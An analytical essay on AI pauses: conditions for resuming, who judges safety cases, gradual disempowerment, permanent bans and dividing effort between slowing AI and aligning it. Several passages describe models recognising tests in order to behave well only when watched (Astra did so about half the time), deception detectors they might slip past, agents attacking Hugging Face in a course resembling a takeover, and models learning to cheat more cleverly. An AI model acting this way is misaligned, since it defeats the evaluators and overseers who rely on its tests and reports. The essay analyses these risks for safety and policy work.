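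| **The end of a lead** | Until a rival catches up | A competitor's progress ends it, not safety |
| **Matching safeguards** at each threshold | Depends on the standard | Somebody has to define what matches |
| **Final risk below 1%** | About 17 years | Ignores the cost of waiting |
| **Near-proof**, taken here as a risk below 0.1% | About 31 years | May never happen |
| **Broad scientific consensus** | Until scientists agree | They may disagree for decades, or agree and be wrong |
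| **A running comparison** of the benefits and costs of waiting | About 9 years at a background risk of 0.75%, or 20 years at 0.1% | Requires estimates that nobody can make reliably |

The running comparison makes the best use of the time if its figures are right, but its results are harder to accept if safety research stalls. Suppose the final risk falls to 5% after eight years and then stops falling, with no new method in prospect. More waiting would only add background risk, so the comparison favours building superintelligence despite the 5% chance of catastrophe. Under either of the numerical limits, people would never build it. Many people would refuse a 5% risk of extinction whatever they would lose by waiting. They need a fixed limit, although it may make the pause permanent.

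People who use a running comparison also have to look more than a year ahead. Suppose the risk from going ahead would stay at 20% for three years, after which a new method might reduce it to 5%. If they looked only one year ahead each time, they would see no benefit and stop waiting. But at a background risk of 0.75% a year, going ahead at once gives an 80% chance of a safe outcome, while waiting for the method gives about 93% if it works and 78% if it fails. Waiting is worthwhile if the method has more than about a 12% chance of working.

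People can observe a scientific consensus without estimating either risk, and a company can't manipulate it as easily as its own safety review. The Asilomar scientists reached agreement in four days, but they only had to agree on precautions. Agreeing that the experiments were harmless would have taken much longer. Supporters of AI pauses could likewise ask for consensus on what would contain a failure, at least for systems that can still be contained.

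### Who judges, and on what evidence?

At present, the companies mostly judge their own evidence. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, Google DeepMind has several internal councils, and OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group and a board committee. The members of these bodies know the models well, but a decision to stop can cost their company a great deal. Investors may object less than one would expect. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delay, although one morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year's delay.

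Outside evaluators are more independent, but they need the company to give them access. Zvi writes in his review of Amodei's essay that companies have not given them the same access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets. He also asks who would decide whether legally required risk reports are good enough, since a company could follow the wording of such a law without taking it seriously. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. This could give evaluators common rules, but the companies would still be writing their own rules.

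Human judges may also come to depend on AI. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, and it already uses automated investigators to follow up on alarms. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* warns developers against letting AI systems assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. It also notes that nobody has clearly defined meaningful human approval of AI that improves itself. A person who signs a report that only other models have checked may approve the next step without knowing whether it is safe.

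Even an independent judge with full access would have trouble assessing a model that recognises tests, as Astra did about half the time. How much this matters depends on which tests the model recognises. A dangerous model might misbehave in one in ten of the situations it takes for real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognised a random half of 100 tests, it would have only about a 0.5% chance of passing all of the other 50, so testers could compensate by running twice as many tests.

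But recognition is probably not random. Testers can take everyday tasks from real work, but they have to stage a chance to steal weights or take over a data centre, and staged situations are easier to spot. A dangerous model that recognises 98 of 100 such tests has an 81% chance of a perfect record. Suppose the judges initially saw a 20% chance that the model was dangerous, and that a safe model would always pass. A perfect record should lower their estimate to about 0.1% if recognition is random, but only to 17% if the model recognises 98% of the tests.

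Judges can look for evidence that does not depend on fooling the model. OpenAI monitors its models during real work inside the company, where there is no test to recognise, and runs detectors on their internal activity at every step. A model probably has less control over that activity than over what it writes. But a model waiting for a rare opportunity might do nothing wrong in ordinary work, and the detectors may miss forms of deception they weren't trained to find. Developers can test the detectors by putting models they have deliberately made deceptive through the same staged situations. If the detectors usually expose those models even when the models recognise the test, a clean result on a new model is much stronger evidence. If they don't, judges learn little from a clean result, and a company that has to make a safety case should not resume.

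## Would solving alignment, or never building superintelligence, be enough?

At best, a safety case shows that a model will do what its developers intend, or that they can contain it if it doesn't. Outcome safety also requires humanity to stay in charge of its future. A dictator with a perfectly obedient superintelligence would have no alignment problem, but nobody else would have any say in that future.

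If researchers solved alignment permanently, or governments made sure that nobody ever built superintelligence, that would remove one great danger but leave others. Some people hope for a permanent solution like these instead of an endless series of safety cases.

### Whose wishes would an aligned AI follow?

Even if researchers found an alignment method that worked at every level of capability, developers would still have to choose what their AI should pursue. They could give it values that nobody can change later, or they could make it corrigible, meaning it accepts correction and keeps taking instructions from people.

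Fixed values would make any moral mistake permanent. In 1700, many respectable people would have chosen values that allowed slavery, and people today may be just as wrong about how to treat animals, or AI systems that might have feelings. A corrigible AI lets people discover such mistakes, but then a great deal depends on who can instruct it. If only a few people can, they could use it to seize power and keep it, but if anyone can, some people will use it to make weapons. Developers can train an AI to refuse harmful requests, but whoever decides which requests are harmful then holds much of the power.

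The philosopher Toby Ord has argued for a "long reflection", in which humanity would think carefully about its values before taking irreversible steps. An obedient superintelligence could help with this, but only if its owners allowed the reflection to continue and accepted the result. People would therefore need checks on those owners before the superintelligence existed.

An alignment method also won't align the systems of developers who don't use it. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, hopes that aligned AI systems can stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. But he expects people to lose control on the current path, as Zvi reports in *Being Against Handoverism*. Barak's plan also needs a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Even if the leading systems were aligned, somebody would still have to control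 how fast the others advance.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control of their future without any AI disobeying them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, so it has reasons to keep the population healthy, educated and reasonably content. Companies need workers and customers. If AI systems do most of the work and the fighting, those reasons weaken, even if people can still vote and own property.

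No single step has to look like a mistake. A company that keeps people in every important job loses business to one that gives some of those jobs to AI, and a government that insists on human officials falls behind its rivals. Each change makes the next one easier. Once most tax revenue comes from a few owners of AI, for instance, politicians have more reason to write laws that suit those owners. Kulveit and his colleagues fear that people could become unable to reverse the process, even if every AI does what its owner asks.

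The argument is theoretical, but oil states offer a partial comparison. Governments that live on oil revenue often have less reason to answer to their citizens. But Norway had built strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it kept them. This suggests countries can avoid the worst effects if they prepare before the money arrives. Taxing AI and sharing the proceeds would help people live well, but they would then depend on a payment they had less and less power to demand.

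Zvi and others use "handoverism" for the deliberate version, in which people plan to let AI systems take charge. Axios reported that executives at rival companies attributed a mild form of this view to people at Anthropic. Amodei replied that turning government over to AI is a terrible idea. He wrote that people should not give up legitimacy and self-determination for efficiency, even if autocrats made better decisions than democracies, and he applies the same reasoning to rule by AI. He distinguishes such rule from letting AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

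That answers the charge that Amodei wants AI to govern, but gradual disempowerment happens mostly as people hand ordinary tasks to AI one at a time, for good reasons. He does accept that some of this automation may do more harm than good, and he thinks society and government should decide some of those cases.

Other companies have rejected a handover. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay" with one, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control. To keep that promise, OpenAI would have to notice control slipping away and then stop while its rivals carried on. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon has observed that organisations tend to give more and more of themselves over to AI, whatever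 their original goal.

Zvi says that every alternative to a handover he knows of is either worse or unstable, except not building superintelligence at all. He adds that it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build superintelligence without a good plan even for the case where it is aligned. A good plan may exist that nobody has found as of late 2026, but a company that expects to build superintelligence within a few years can't assume that somebody will find one in time.

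### Is a pause easier than solving everything?

Some advocates of a pause argue that any one of these problems could ruin the future if left unsolved, so solving only one would achieve little. A global pause would give researchers more time to work on all of them. It would be hard to achieve, but they think it would be easier than solving every problem in a few years.

Suppose there are five such problems and people have an 80% chance of solving each in time. If the outcomes are independent, people have a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of solving all five. If a pause raised each chance to 95%, the chance of solving all five would rise to about 77%.

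The argument depends on how many problems people must solve in advance. Mass unemployment would be terrible, but a free society could still deal with it after building superintelligence, with AI's help. Under a permanent dictatorship, nobody could put things right. If only two of the five problems can become permanent, the chance without a pause is already 64%. Solutions may also overlap, since the same checks on power can make a coup harder and limit government misuse of AI.

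A pause would also help with some problems more than others. If governments stopped the training of stronger models, businesses could keep replacing workers with existing models, so gradual disempowerment would continue. It would probably be slower, and people could see its effects before the next generation of models arrived.

The easiest pauses to achieve are too short for this kind of work. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project (2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. He estimates that Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar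 work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, but even if the true delays were five times as long, they would last about two years at most, and countries often take longer than that to agree on a new constitution.

America could stop alone for longer, but *stop ai now*, a LessWrong post, points out that the pause would end after a few months or years, and people don't yet know what they would need to work out in that time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious. If China refused to agree, he would resume as slowly as America could without losing the race.

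A pause of many years is much harder to arrange than the ones companies have tried, but countries that managed it would already have shown the kind of cooperation that many of the remaining problems require. The claim that a pause is easier than solving everything is plausible if there are many permanent dangers. However, people would still have to solve those problems during the pause, and the power needed to enforce it could become another problem.

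### Keeping a ban as AI gets cheaper

If nobody ever built superintelligence, nobody would have to align it or decide whom it should obey. Representative Yassamin Ansari has urged Congress to ban it, Common Dreams reports. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, a forum post, cites earlier cases of technological restraint to argue that building it is not inevitable. However, a single successful violation at any time would defeat a permanent ban.

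It would also become cheaper to break. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, notes that the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. He also cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in computer vision about every nine months. If *h* and *a* are these two halving times in years, the cost of training a given system falls by a factor of *K* in

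*T* = log₂ *K* / (1/*h* + 1/*a*) years.

Suppose training a superintelligence would cost $100 billion today if anyone knew how, and that a small group could afford $1 million. The cost would have to fall 100,000-fold. With *h* = 2.5 and *a* = 0.75, that fall would take a little under ten years. If a ban stopped all progress in algorithms but not in chips, the same fall would take about 42 years.

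Barnett thinks training human-level AI may eventually need only about 10²⁴ operations, which cost around $1 million when he wrote. That figure comes from an estimate of the human brain's computing power, so it suggests what may be possible but isn't a forecast. Developers have since trained single models with far more operations without building a superintelligence. The rates of progress also come from an open, well-funded field, and a ban would cut off much of the funding and published research. But the ban would have to keep suppressing both chips and algorithms for as long as it was meant to last.

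Even a small risk of failure adds up. A ban with a 1% chance of failing each year has only a 37% chance of lasting a century. It can hold forever only if that risk keeps shrinking. For example, if the risk starts at 2% and falls by a twentieth every year, the ban has about a 67% chance of never failing. Falling costs would push the risk up.

Barnett compares the incentives to those of tax havens, which persist despite international efforts to stop them because each one profits from refusing to cooperate. A country that developed advanced AI alone could gain far more. But a tax haven doesn't risk killing its own citizens, so the comparison fits only governments that don't believe that advanced AI poses this risk.

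A ban would also give up a great deal. Barnett thinks AI could make people several orders of magnitude richer and speed up cures for ageing and disease. Bostrom's 2003 case for long delays would justify waiting more than 10 million years to cut the risk to humanity's survival by one percentage point. Barnett objects that this case assumes that living people are replaceable, that the future's value is proportional to its resources, that distant centuries deserve full weight, and that a civilisation delayed for so long would be just as valuable. He finds the last assumption especially weak, because human values could change greatly over such a long delay. His objection is weak against a delay of 20 years. Even if Bostrom was right, his argument supports only a delay that eventually ends, since a permanent ban could forfeit the future he wanted to protect.

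### How a pause could become permanent

Many supporters of a pause want it to end, but they may not be able to control whether it does. In 2023 Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. He thought governments could do this by banning AI outright, repeatedly extending a temporary pause, or regulating so strictly that nobody could build anything.

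His example of the extended pause is Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The moratorium became part of a complete phase-out. His example of strict regulation is the United States, where companies may legally build nuclear plants but capacity has hardly changed since 1990. He also expects people who fear for their jobs to support an AI pause. He doubts that anyone could prove within decades that a system wasn't hiding its intentions, if the law demanded such proof.

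Barnett's examples show that restrictions can outlast their original purpose, but they are weaker evidence that a ban would be permanent and worldwide. Germany had already legislated a nuclear phase-out in 2002, and other countries kept building reactors. Barnett also lists the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests, which states later turned into a treaty. But the moratorium collapsed before the treaty, when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and the United States followed.

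Barnett concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. One commenter on *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* replied that people and states would almost certainly give up the pause first. If so, a pause is more likely to end too early than to last forever. Barnett's argument about falling costs also supports this conclusion, because more people gain the means to restart development as costs fall.

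In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, posted on LessWrong on 30 November 2026, wolajacy (2026) argues that Moore's law (the steady improvement of chips) and growing investment are the only two basic forces driving AI forward. Because investment depends on momentum and market mood, wolajacy thinks a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long period with little money or progress, and that restarting would then be difficult. Wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

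Investors could well lose interest, but that would more likely cause a long delay than a permanent end. At fivefold growth a year, the computing power used for training rises a thousandfold in a little over four years. If budgets stopped growing and chip prices halved every two and a half years, the same increase would take about 25 years. Better algorithms would shorten the wait. AI also went through winters, periods of reduced funding, in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s, and investors returned both times. A collapse in investment would at least leave a smaller overhang.

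Grace (2026) had answered the general worry three weeks earlier in *Live disagreements with people around me*. She thinks the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time is low, because people won't forget such a valuable technology. She compares those who worry about it to someone on fire who refuses help for fear of never getting warm again. She thinks they trust themselves too much and should have more trust in future generations.

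She is persuasive about "never", but her own research on technological restraint makes a delay of decades look quite possible. The American ban on strep A vaccine trials, one of her examples, lasted about 30 years. That is a short time for humanity, but many people alive today will not live another 30 years.

The campaign group PauseAI proposes in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* to prevent a permanent ban by stating in advance the conditions for resuming development. That helps only if people can meet the conditions. PauseAI wants sufficient agreement that people know how to build aligned AI, however powerful it becomes, and such agreement may be nearly as hard to reach as proof. Another commenter on Barnett's essay suggested keeping the restrictions on dangerous systems while allowing particular kinds of AI once experts consider them safe. People would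 then get some of the benefits of AI without settling whether superintelligence is safe.

### Tools instead of agents

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would make a version of this permanent. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. A program that predicts protein shapes may far exceed human ability, but it does only one kind of task and doesn't pursue plans. A self-driving car acts by itself, but it can only drive. Aguirre wants people to build powerful tools like these, but not systems that combine all three properties.

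This would sacrifice much less than stopping AI altogether. Doctors could still use AI to find drugs, and better tools might make a long wait less dangerous. At Carlsmith's background risk of 0.1% a year, civilisation has about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. If tools halved that risk, the chance would rise to 61%. Countries that already had cheap energy and good medicine would also have less reason to break the ban.

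The boundary between tools and agents is hard to maintain for general models. A programmer can turn a model that answers questions into an agent by writing software that lets it use a computer and feeds the results back to it until it finishes a task. Companies already sell such agents. If a general tool were far more intelligent than people, anyone with a copy of its weights could try to convert it. Governments would therefore have to limit the intelligence of general models as well as their autonomy. Narrow tools are safer in this respect, because the same software would not turn a protein model into a general agent. But they are less useful, so companies would keep asking for something more general.

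A world with only AI tools would still face some of the dangers that remain after alignment. A few people could use narrow AI for surveillance or weapons, and automation could still weaken workers' influence. These dangers should grow more slowly without a superintelligence, so people would have more chances to respond.

### What each side would have to show

Whether the fear of a permanent pause is a good reason to reject a temporary one depends on how likely permanence is and how bad it would be. Let a good future with superintelligence have a value of 1 and a catastrophe 0. Let *v* be the value of a world that never builds it. Suppose building it now has an 80% chance of going well, and that a pause would raise this to 95% but has a chance *q* of never ending. Leaving aside background risk during the pause, the pause is better if

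0.95(1 − *q*) + *qv* > 0.8.

If a world without superintelligence is worth nothing, the pause is better only if *q*, the chance that it lasts forever, is below about 16%. If that world is worth half as much as the good future, *q* can be as high as 33%. If it is worth at least 0.8 times as much, the pause is better whatever *q* is.

Barnett and wolajacy would therefore have to show that a world without superintelligence is much worse than a good future with it, and that a pause has a substantial chance of never ending. Barnett's estimate of 10% to 50% doesn't establish the second point, because it covers any open-ended delay of more than ten years. He also argued for accepting the risk of building AI partly because there was no firm evidence that real systems behave dangerously. The attack on Hugging Face has since provided some, but it doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. Grace's side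 would have to show that people would resume development even if nobody could meet a strict safety standard, and explain who would have the authority to relax that standard.

The problems that remain after alignment also affect this comparison. Suppose that even an aligned superintelligence has a 30% chance of leading to dictatorship or another permanent disaster, and that a pause does not change that chance. Then building now has a 56% chance of going well, and building after the pause has about a 67% chance. If a world without superintelligence is still worth half as much as the good future, the pause is better as long as *q* is below about 64%, nearly twice the earlier limit.

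People who expect alignment to be enough would have to show how power will stay divided once a few organisations own obedient superintelligences, and what will stop developers who skip the alignment work. Supporters of a permanent ban would have to show that inspectors can keep up with cheaper chips and better algorithms for centuries without becoming tyrants. Aguirre's supporters have a narrower task. They would have to find out how capable a general tool can become before it is too dangerous for anyone to turn it into an agent, and researchers could begin that work now.

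## How should effort be divided between slowing AI and aligning it?

People who want to reduce the risk from AI have limited money and time to divide between slowing AI and aligning it. Far more people develop AI than try to align it, so a few hundred campaigners may seem to have little hope of slowing development and better prospects as alignment researchers. Supporters of slowing AI answered this worry in 2022 with a short calculation.

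### People, output and time

If *N* people work on alignment, each produces *w* units of research a year, and superintelligence is *t* years away, then before it arrives they will produce

*W* = *N* · *w* · *t*

units of research. A 10% increase in any of the three raises the total by 10%. On this argument, 10% more time is worth as much as 10% more people, because everybody in the field gets to use the extra time.

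Adding people usually increases research output less than proportionally, because they duplicate each other's work and experienced researchers have to take time to train them. If output grows with the square root of headcount, 10% more people yield about 5% more research (√1.1 ≈ 1.049), while 10% more time still yields 10% more. The field would need 21% more people to match 10% more time. Time can also have diminishing returns if researchers run out of good ideas during a long pause, but this is less of a concern over a few months.

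The comparison is different for a single person. Suppose 1,000 people work on alignment, 30,000 work on making AI more capable, and one year remains. With square-root returns, one more alignment researcher adds 0.05% to the research. A campaigner would have to delay superintelligence by a little over four hours to do as much good. If one of the 30,000 quits and nothing else changes, the delay is only about nine minutes, so that person would do roughly 30 times as much good by joining the alignment researchers. A campaigner can do more good than an alignment researcher only by changing what thousands of other people do, for instance through a law or a treaty.

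How much time 10% amounts to depends on how much is left. According to Zvi's *AI #194*, Daniel Kokotajlo's baseline scenario in November 2026 had AI research running away in 2027, and Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of training on human feedback, saw a material risk of an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Zvi thinks many people have shifted too far toward expecting this soon, and tells his readers to be ready for a mostly normal 2029 as well. If one year is left, 10% is about five weeks. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which in that case, with square-root returns, is worth 11 to 17 extra researchers in a field of 1,000.

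### How large a share should go to slowing?

Either effort can fail. Suppose a charity could hire 10% more researchers, who have a 90% chance of being useful, or pay for a campaign that would add 10% more time if it succeeded. On average, the researchers would add about 4.4% to the field's output, so the campaign is better if its chance of success is above 44%. If output grew in proportion to headcount, the campaign would need more than a 90% chance of success.

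For the field as a whole, the best choice is often a mixture, because extra time is useless if nobody does research in it. Let *f* be the share of people who work on slowing AI. Let *g* be the proportion by which they would lengthen the remaining time if all of them did so, averaged over success and failure. The amount of alignment research is then proportional to

√(1 − *f*) · (1 + *gf*),

which is highest at *f* = 2/3 − 1/(3*g*), or at zero if *g* is one half or less.

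| Extra time if everyone worked on slowing | Best share for slowing | Gain in alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | None | None |
| 100% | 33% | 9% |
| 200% | 50% | 41% |
| 500% | 60% | 153% |

The share of the field that should work on slowing AI never exceeds two thirds, however good the campaigners are. A small group's choice is closer to all or nothing, because other people will do alignment research whatever it decides. A group that makes up 1% of the field should put everyone into slowing AI if it expects to add more than about 0.5% to the remaining time, or roughly two days for each year remaining, and otherwise put everyone into alignment.

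The formula counts only alignment research, not other uses of time such as writing laws. It also treats people as interchangeable, though a lawyer would probably add little to an interpretability team.

### An exchange that ended in near agreement

In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) debate this choice. They exchanged statements in private, revised them in response to each other until both agreed to stop, and published the final pair on the forum LessWrong on 28 November. Each reports convincing the other on many points, but readers can't tell which arguments changed whose mind because only the final statements were published.

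Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026), a digest from a satirical site written by an AI, outlines the statements. By its account, cousin_it thinks people undervalue activism to slow AI, because the laboratories move faster than society can, and would shift some money towards it. His example is Ralph Nader, the American consumer advocate, who made cars safer without working on car technology. Nader is a good example of how outsiders can force an industry to act. But carmakers already knew how to fit seat belts, whereas nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, so AI campaigners also need someone to work out how to do it.

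Herd answers that the choice depends on the project, and the post links to a spreadsheet where readers can enter their own estimates. His top priority is to find out whether alignment results on today's models predict anything about superhuman ones. People now mostly guess about this.

The exchange also covers how one kind of work can damage the other. If alignment researchers remove the visible symptoms of misalignment, the public sees fewer warning shots (alarming incidents that people survive) and may become less cautious. Researchers could hold such work back until the last minute so that the warnings happen, but Barlark reports that the exchange compares this to playing chicken with the headlights off.

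Resignations raise a similar problem. According to the same digest, ideally under 5% of the companies' alignment staff would quit loudly, along with a larger share of the people who work on capabilities. If every worried employee left, only optimists would remain to make the decisions. As a rough check on the 5% figure, the square-root rule implies that if 5% of all alignment researchers stopped work, the field would lose about 2.5% of its output. With a year left, the publicity from their resignations would have to gain nine or ten extra days to make up for that. The actual loss is probably smaller, because many of them would continue their research elsewhere.

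Both authors wanted people to work urgently on slowing AI and aligning it at the same time, and to build better models for choosing between the two.

### Scott Alexander's case against stopping alone

A louder dispute had started four weeks earlier. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, sorts the AI Futures Project's plans for handling advanced AI into two groups. Plan A is to work for a global pause that would ideally last decades. Plan C applies if that fails. The leading companies, if they take alignment seriously, would pause together for as long as their joint lead over less careful rivals lasts. They would spend that time on alignment work with systems close to superintelligence, then release the result at the last possible moment. Alexander calls Plan C dangerous but finds it hard to think of anything better if there is no global pause.

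The plans need different preparations. Plan A benefits from technology for verifying a treaty and from politicians who understand the danger. Plan C needs careful companies to be far ahead, have strong alignment teams, and use their lead for safety. Alexander thinks people in AI safety prepared mainly for Plan C until about 2023, rightly put more effort into Plan A after ChatGPT drew public attention to AI, and have now shifted too far in that direction.

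He argues against "SURA", short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Its supporters, as he describes them, hold that a careful company must stop even if its rivals carry on, careful employees must quit whatever their role, and a careful country must restrict AI even if others don't. He objects that they have no plan for a race that continues anyway, and that they give up the preparations for Plan C in exchange for at most a tiny improvement in the odds of Plan A.

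Alexander doesn't expect Plan A to succeed. In March, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026) discussed a protest that asked each AI company to promise to stop if all the others did. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already agreed informally to something similar. Alexander thought the request was reasonable, but so unlikely to succeed that protests would mainly raise awareness.

His conclusion depends heavily on how likely Plan C is to end well. Suppose, for example, with invented numbers, that a global pause has a 20% chance of happening and a 95% chance of ending well if it does, and that Plan C, the alternative, has a 70% chance of ending well. The overall chance of a good outcome is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 75%, and about three quarters of that comes from Plan C. If the careful companies stopped alone and Plan C's chance fell by a seventh, to 60%, their example would have to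 raise the chance of a global pause from 20% to about 43% to compensate. But for someone who gives Plan C only a 10% chance, losing a seventh of it hardly matters, and raising the chance of a pause from 20% to just over 21% would justify stopping.

### The replies

Zvi agrees that the world as a whole should prepare for both plans. He thinks Alexander's strongest point is that Plan C accounts for a large share of the possible successes. He says the practical differences are smaller than they may first appear, because Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause and objects only to people who push mainly or exclusively for stopping. Zvi also denies that such people are a majority, let alone that their view is a consensus.

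The two men would probably give similar advice to a donor choosing between treaty verification and alignment grants, but their advice to an employee deciding whether to resign differs much more. Zvi thinks it obvious that people who leave major laboratories and raise the alarm help the cause of a pause, and perhaps help Plan C too. He concedes that Plan C would suffer if every careful company stopped, but one more resignation could help or hurt it. He also argues that building something that might kill everyone is wrong in itself, even if somebody else would otherwise build it. He allows that people might still have to do it at some point, but thinks they should then admit what they are doing.

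A company also has options between racing and dropping out. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause in which a company stops capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if nobody follows. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, without negotiating a definition. Alexander's objection has much less force against this version, since the company loses at most part of its lead and gains alignment researchers meanwhile. Irving adds that a promise to stop if others do isn't simply easier to ask for, because keeping it would require executives to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' behaviour, which companies rarely do.

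Plan C also requires a lead. In an exchange that Zvi reproduces, Alexander gives a really good version of the plan at least a 90% chance of working, compared with his overall 25% chance of doom. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect a lead of 6 to 12 months to produce a solution to alignment. The real lead may be far shorter, as CA23 (2026) argues in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic will probably have less than a month. Alexander's 90% assumes much better conditions than he expects, so it is weak evidence of how well Plan C would work with such a short lead.

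Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) that the reasoning behind Plan C amounts to the same thing as open jingoism, since both tell the good guys to build dangerous AI before the bad guys can. Alexander once praised logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon", one that works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for everyone. Buterin objects that the argument for Plan C fails Alexander's own test, because any company or country that thinks well of itself can use it, and if they all do, they all speed up.

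*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reports Alexander's reply that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He accepts that the companies may fail to arrange one. His reply shows that he does not prefer a race, but Plan C still has a drawback if careful companies speed up to get ahead.

Suppose the leading companies bring superintelligence forward by a month and gain a month's lead. Every alignment researcher loses a month, and only those at the leading companies, say a tenth of the field, get one back. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez guess that stronger models would make that month 5 to 10 times as productive. If output is proportional to headcount, the researchers at the leading companies recover between half and all of the lost research. If output grows with the square root of headcount, they produce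 about 1.6 to 3.2 times what the field lost. So the trade may be worthwhile, provided that the companies do stop and use their lead for alignment research.

### Carlsmith's case for keeping both

Carlsmith favours restraint, but he disagrees with advocates who want the AI safety community to give up nearly all technical work. He thinks this work is worthwhile even if alignment is hard, especially work on making automated alignment researchers safe. The formula above supports his view, since a pause produces no alignment research if everyone has left to campaign for the pause.

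He is equally critical of people who dismiss restraint. He writes that if they admit that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only by slowing down, their plan for those scenarios is "to die". But he wants supporters of restraint to accept that it may turn out not to be worthwhile, even while a significant risk of misalignment remains.

### What the disagreement depends on

Modest efforts to add researchers or time matter most to people who think alignment is moderately hard. Suppose the field will produce 100 units of research before superintelligence. If alignment needs only 20, neither extra people nor extra time is necessary. If it needs 10,000, 10% more of either makes no difference, and only a very long pause would help. Someone who thinks every factor of ten between 1 and 10,000 is equally likely would give the field a 50% chance of success. Increasing research by 10% would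 raise that to 51%, and increasing it tenfold would raise it to 75%. People who think alignment is extremely hard therefore have reason to prefer a long pause, during which people could also try approaches other than today's alignment research, such as raising human intelligence, which Alexander mentions.

Researchers disagree widely about how hard alignment is. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he expects current methods to be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argues that models learn human values from their training text, and that progress is smooth enough for developers to fail many times and correct their mistakes. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Both reached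 these views before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, takes that attack as evidence for the opposite view. He argues that it followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not see humans as obstacles or aim for complete control. He puts the chance of a takeover close to 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and he thinks no available remedy is reliable yet. He spends most of his time leading an organisation working on a theoretical backup in case today's alignment methods fail completely, and he also thinks developers should probably slow down now.

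Companies' strategies depend on the same belief. Amodei writes that people can make the risks very small if they make the right choices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi replies that only this belief could justify Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier while setting an example of good practice. He adds that the example is still woefully inadequate.

The division of effort also depends on how likely people think coordination is, and they may hold slowing AI to a stricter standard than alignment. Grace noticed in 2022 that people in AI safety were eager to put huge efforts into very hard technical problems, but took the difficulty of slowing AI as a reason to stop thinking about it. It is fair to compare the two, because a campaign to slow AI with a 10% chance of success may be a better use of money than an alignment research programme with a 5% chance, though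 the real chances are not well known.

The last belief is about whether work on one side harms the other. Casper, who wants to halt alignment research, holds an extreme version of this concern, and the worry about warning shots is a milder one. In the other direction, Carlsmith warns that a badly run campaign for restraint could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. Grace doubts that involving the public is very dangerous, and thinks the harm from too much regulation is minuscule compared with the harm from too little.

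Rival campaigns can also undermine each other. *Seth Herd's Shortform* pointed out that people who think doom is about 99% likely try to shut down all research on general AI, even though they expect to fail, while most others who have studied the risk think doom is much less likely. When both groups talk to the public, Herd wrote, much of their effort cancels out. A politician who hears from one expert that alignment is hopeless and from another that it needs more money may well act on neither view.
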